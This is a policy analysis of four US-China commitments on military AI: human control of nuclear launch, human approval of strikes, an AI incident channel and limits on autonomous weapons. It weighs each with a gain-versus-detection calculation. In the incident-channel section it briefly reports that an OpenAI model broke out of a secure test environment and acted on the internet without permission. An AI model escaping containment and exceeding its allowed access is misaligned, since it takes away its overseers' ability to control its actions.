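| Commitment | Does keeping it serve both sides? | Could the other side see a breach? | What would a breach gain? | How easily could a successor drop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use | Yes | Hardly at all | Very little, except to a government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike | Easily, but with little reason to |
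| Human approval of major strikes | Yes in peacetime, less clearly in a war | Hardly at all | Speed, and weapons that still work when communications fail | Very easily, because there is no published text |
| Incident channel | Yes, though a report may embarrass the side that makes it | An unanswered call, yes; an unreported incident, often not | Secrecy, or a way to protest about something else | Easily, because it seems to depend on two officials |
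| Limits on autonomous weapons | Only if the limits are narrow | Some of the hardware, but not the software | Possibly a large military advantage | Easily if political; after a notice period if a treaty |

The second and third questions matter most together. In the earlier calculation, whether a government benefited from breaking an accord depended on the gain (G), the loss if the partner responded (L) and the chance that the partner would both detect the breach and respond (q). For a promise about software or procedures inside a command post, q may be close to zero, so compliance depends almost entirely on G. If G is zero or negative, a government never benefits from breaking the promise, even if the breach would go undetected. If G is 1 and L is 30, a 4 per cent chance of detection and response is enough to deter a breach. If G is also 30, the chance must be at least 50 per cent.

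### Human control of nuclear use

For this promise, G is probably negative most of the time. A government that let a machine launch nuclear weapons would risk starting a nuclear war by mistake, and its leader would give up the most important decision a leader can make. Trump and Xi would each want to keep that decision even without a promise from the other.

The main exception is a government that fears an attack could kill its leaders before they ordered retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this case. It was highly automated but still relied on people, reportedly using sensors to detect a nuclear attack and able to pass launch authority to a few officers in a bunker. China's nuclear forces are now larger and more mobile, which should make an automatic response less attractive to its leaders than it might once have been.

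A more likely danger is that the human decision becomes a formality. The United States can already launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before the attack lands, and the Pentagon says China is moving towards the same ability. A leader deciding whether to launch on warning would have minutes and might rely heavily on what the warning system reported. The Lima statement does not limit the use of AI in such systems.

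Either government could therefore reasonably expect the other to leave the final nuclear decision to a person. This expectation rests on each side's interests and would be nearly the same if Biden and Xi had made no statement. The statement is still useful because it gives each side a basis for asking what "human control" means in the other's forces. But keeping a promise that requires no sacrifice is weak evidence of good faith, as Yoder and Haynes found in their experiment, so years of compliance here should do little to build trust on harder promises.

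A later U.S. president could drop the statement without anyone's approval. However, in December 2024 Congress made it national policy that AI should not weaken the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. That law would outlast a change of president, though it gives China no rights. A Chinese successor would face even fewer formal obstacles, but would have the same reasons as Xi to keep control.

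### Human approval of major strikes

Bessent's understanding is harder to keep than the Lima statement, because armed forces can gain by breaking it. In a war over Taiwan, each side would try to jam the other's communications, and a drone that must wait for permission to attack cannot do so once it loses contact with its operator. A side that let its weapons choose their own targets might win an engagement while the other side's drones were waiting.

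Existing American rules do not clearly require what Bessent described. The standard in the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in January 2023, is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American officials have long said that this need not mean a person approves each attack. A commander could use judgement in sending out a group of drones with instructions about what to attack, then let them carry out the attacks on their own. This would comply with the narrowest of Bessent's three versions, since a human began the operation, but it might not comply with the broadest.

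Even where a person approves every target, the approval may mean little. Suppose a command strikes 1,000 targets in a day and ten officers share the approvals over twelve hours. Each officer would have about seven minutes per target to check the intelligence, consider the risk to civilians and decide.

Each government would probably keep a human in charge of starting a major operation against the other, because that decision could begin a war between nuclear powers and no political leader would want to leave it to a program. Once fighting had begun, neither side should expect the other to keep requiring human approval for individual strikes if this put its forces at a serious disadvantage. The understanding might therefore help prevent an accidental war without doing much to restrain a deliberate one.

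The understanding also depends heavily on who is in office. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his successor would find it recorded only in an interview, with no written agreement. Chinese officials who remember the US withdrawal from the Iran nuclear agreement have little reason to expect a new president to feel bound by the understanding. They would also lose little if it lapsed, because China has given up nothing in return.

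### An incident channel

Both governments would benefit from hearing quickly that a dangerous AI incident was an accident, but reporting would embarrass the government with the most to report. Prescott describes several incidents that American companies disclosed around the time of the September summit, including an OpenAI model that broke out of a secure test environment and acted on the internet without permission. If such a model had reached Chinese systems, American officials would have had to decide whether to tell a rival that one of their country's leading companies had lost control of its product. Chinese officials in the same position would face less pressure from the press to disclose the incident.

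A warning arrives only if several things go right. Suppose a government has an 80 per cent chance of noticing an incident in its own country in time, a 50 per cent chance of deciding to report it, and a 90 per cent chance of reaching someone on the other side with the authority to act. The other side would then receive a useful warning in only 36 per cent of cases. In this invented example, the decision to report is the least likely step, so an agreed list of incidents that each side must report would help more than technical improvements to the line. The list would give officials less room to decide that silence was safer.

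Both governments have run similar channels before, so their past conduct is more informative here than for the other commitments. China stopped military meetings in August 2022 over Taiwan, and its defence minister declined an American call after the balloon incident. The AI channel might do better because it comes under the trade talks, which both governments have kept going through many quarrels. That would also make it vulnerable to a collapse of the trade truce, which currently runs only to 10 January 2027. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes that the September meeting left disputes over Taiwan and technology unresolved.

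The United States could reasonably expect China to answer calls while relations are tolerable and to stop answering during a serious dispute over Taiwan. China could expect the United States to use the channel when an incident threatened both countries, and perhaps also to make accusations through it, since Bessent says Chinese models are being used in cyberattacks. Neither should expect the other to disclose an incident it could keep secret. These expectations are judgements too, and the first real incident could change them quickly.

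### Limits on autonomous weapons

A limit on weapons that choose and attack targets on their own would be the hardest of the four to keep. Both countries are building such weapons partly to fight each other. In 2023 the Pentagon began a programme called Replicator to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones, which its officials said would help counter China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. China makes most of the world's small commercial drones and could produce military ones in very large numbers.

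China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, though not on developing them. But it defines these weapons so narrowly that the ban would cover almost nothing an armed force would want. Among other things, a weapon would have to be impossible to stop once started and able to learn beyond what its makers expected. China could therefore accept a ban on its own terms and change nothing. The United States has opposed a new treaty on the subject, and it would have good reason to call such a ban worthless.

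A broader limit would face every problem in the table. The gain from cheating (G) could be large, and q would be low because a breach in software would be almost impossible to detect. Each government should therefore expect the other to be tempted to cheat, and to suspect it of the same temptation.

The record of American withdrawals would also matter far more here than for the first three commitments. Those don't require either side to give up a weapon, so each loses very little if the other withdraws. But if China closed production lines for autonomous weapons or stopped training units to use them, it could need years to recover after the United States withdrew.

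On present evidence, neither government could reasonably expect the other to keep a broad limit on autonomous weapons. This is the firmest of the four judgements. A few narrow limits look more promising. Jiang's proposed ban on unmanned craft carrying nuclear weapons would cover a weapon that neither country is known to have deployed, and both have reason to fear losing control of one. Rules for drones modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement could also last.
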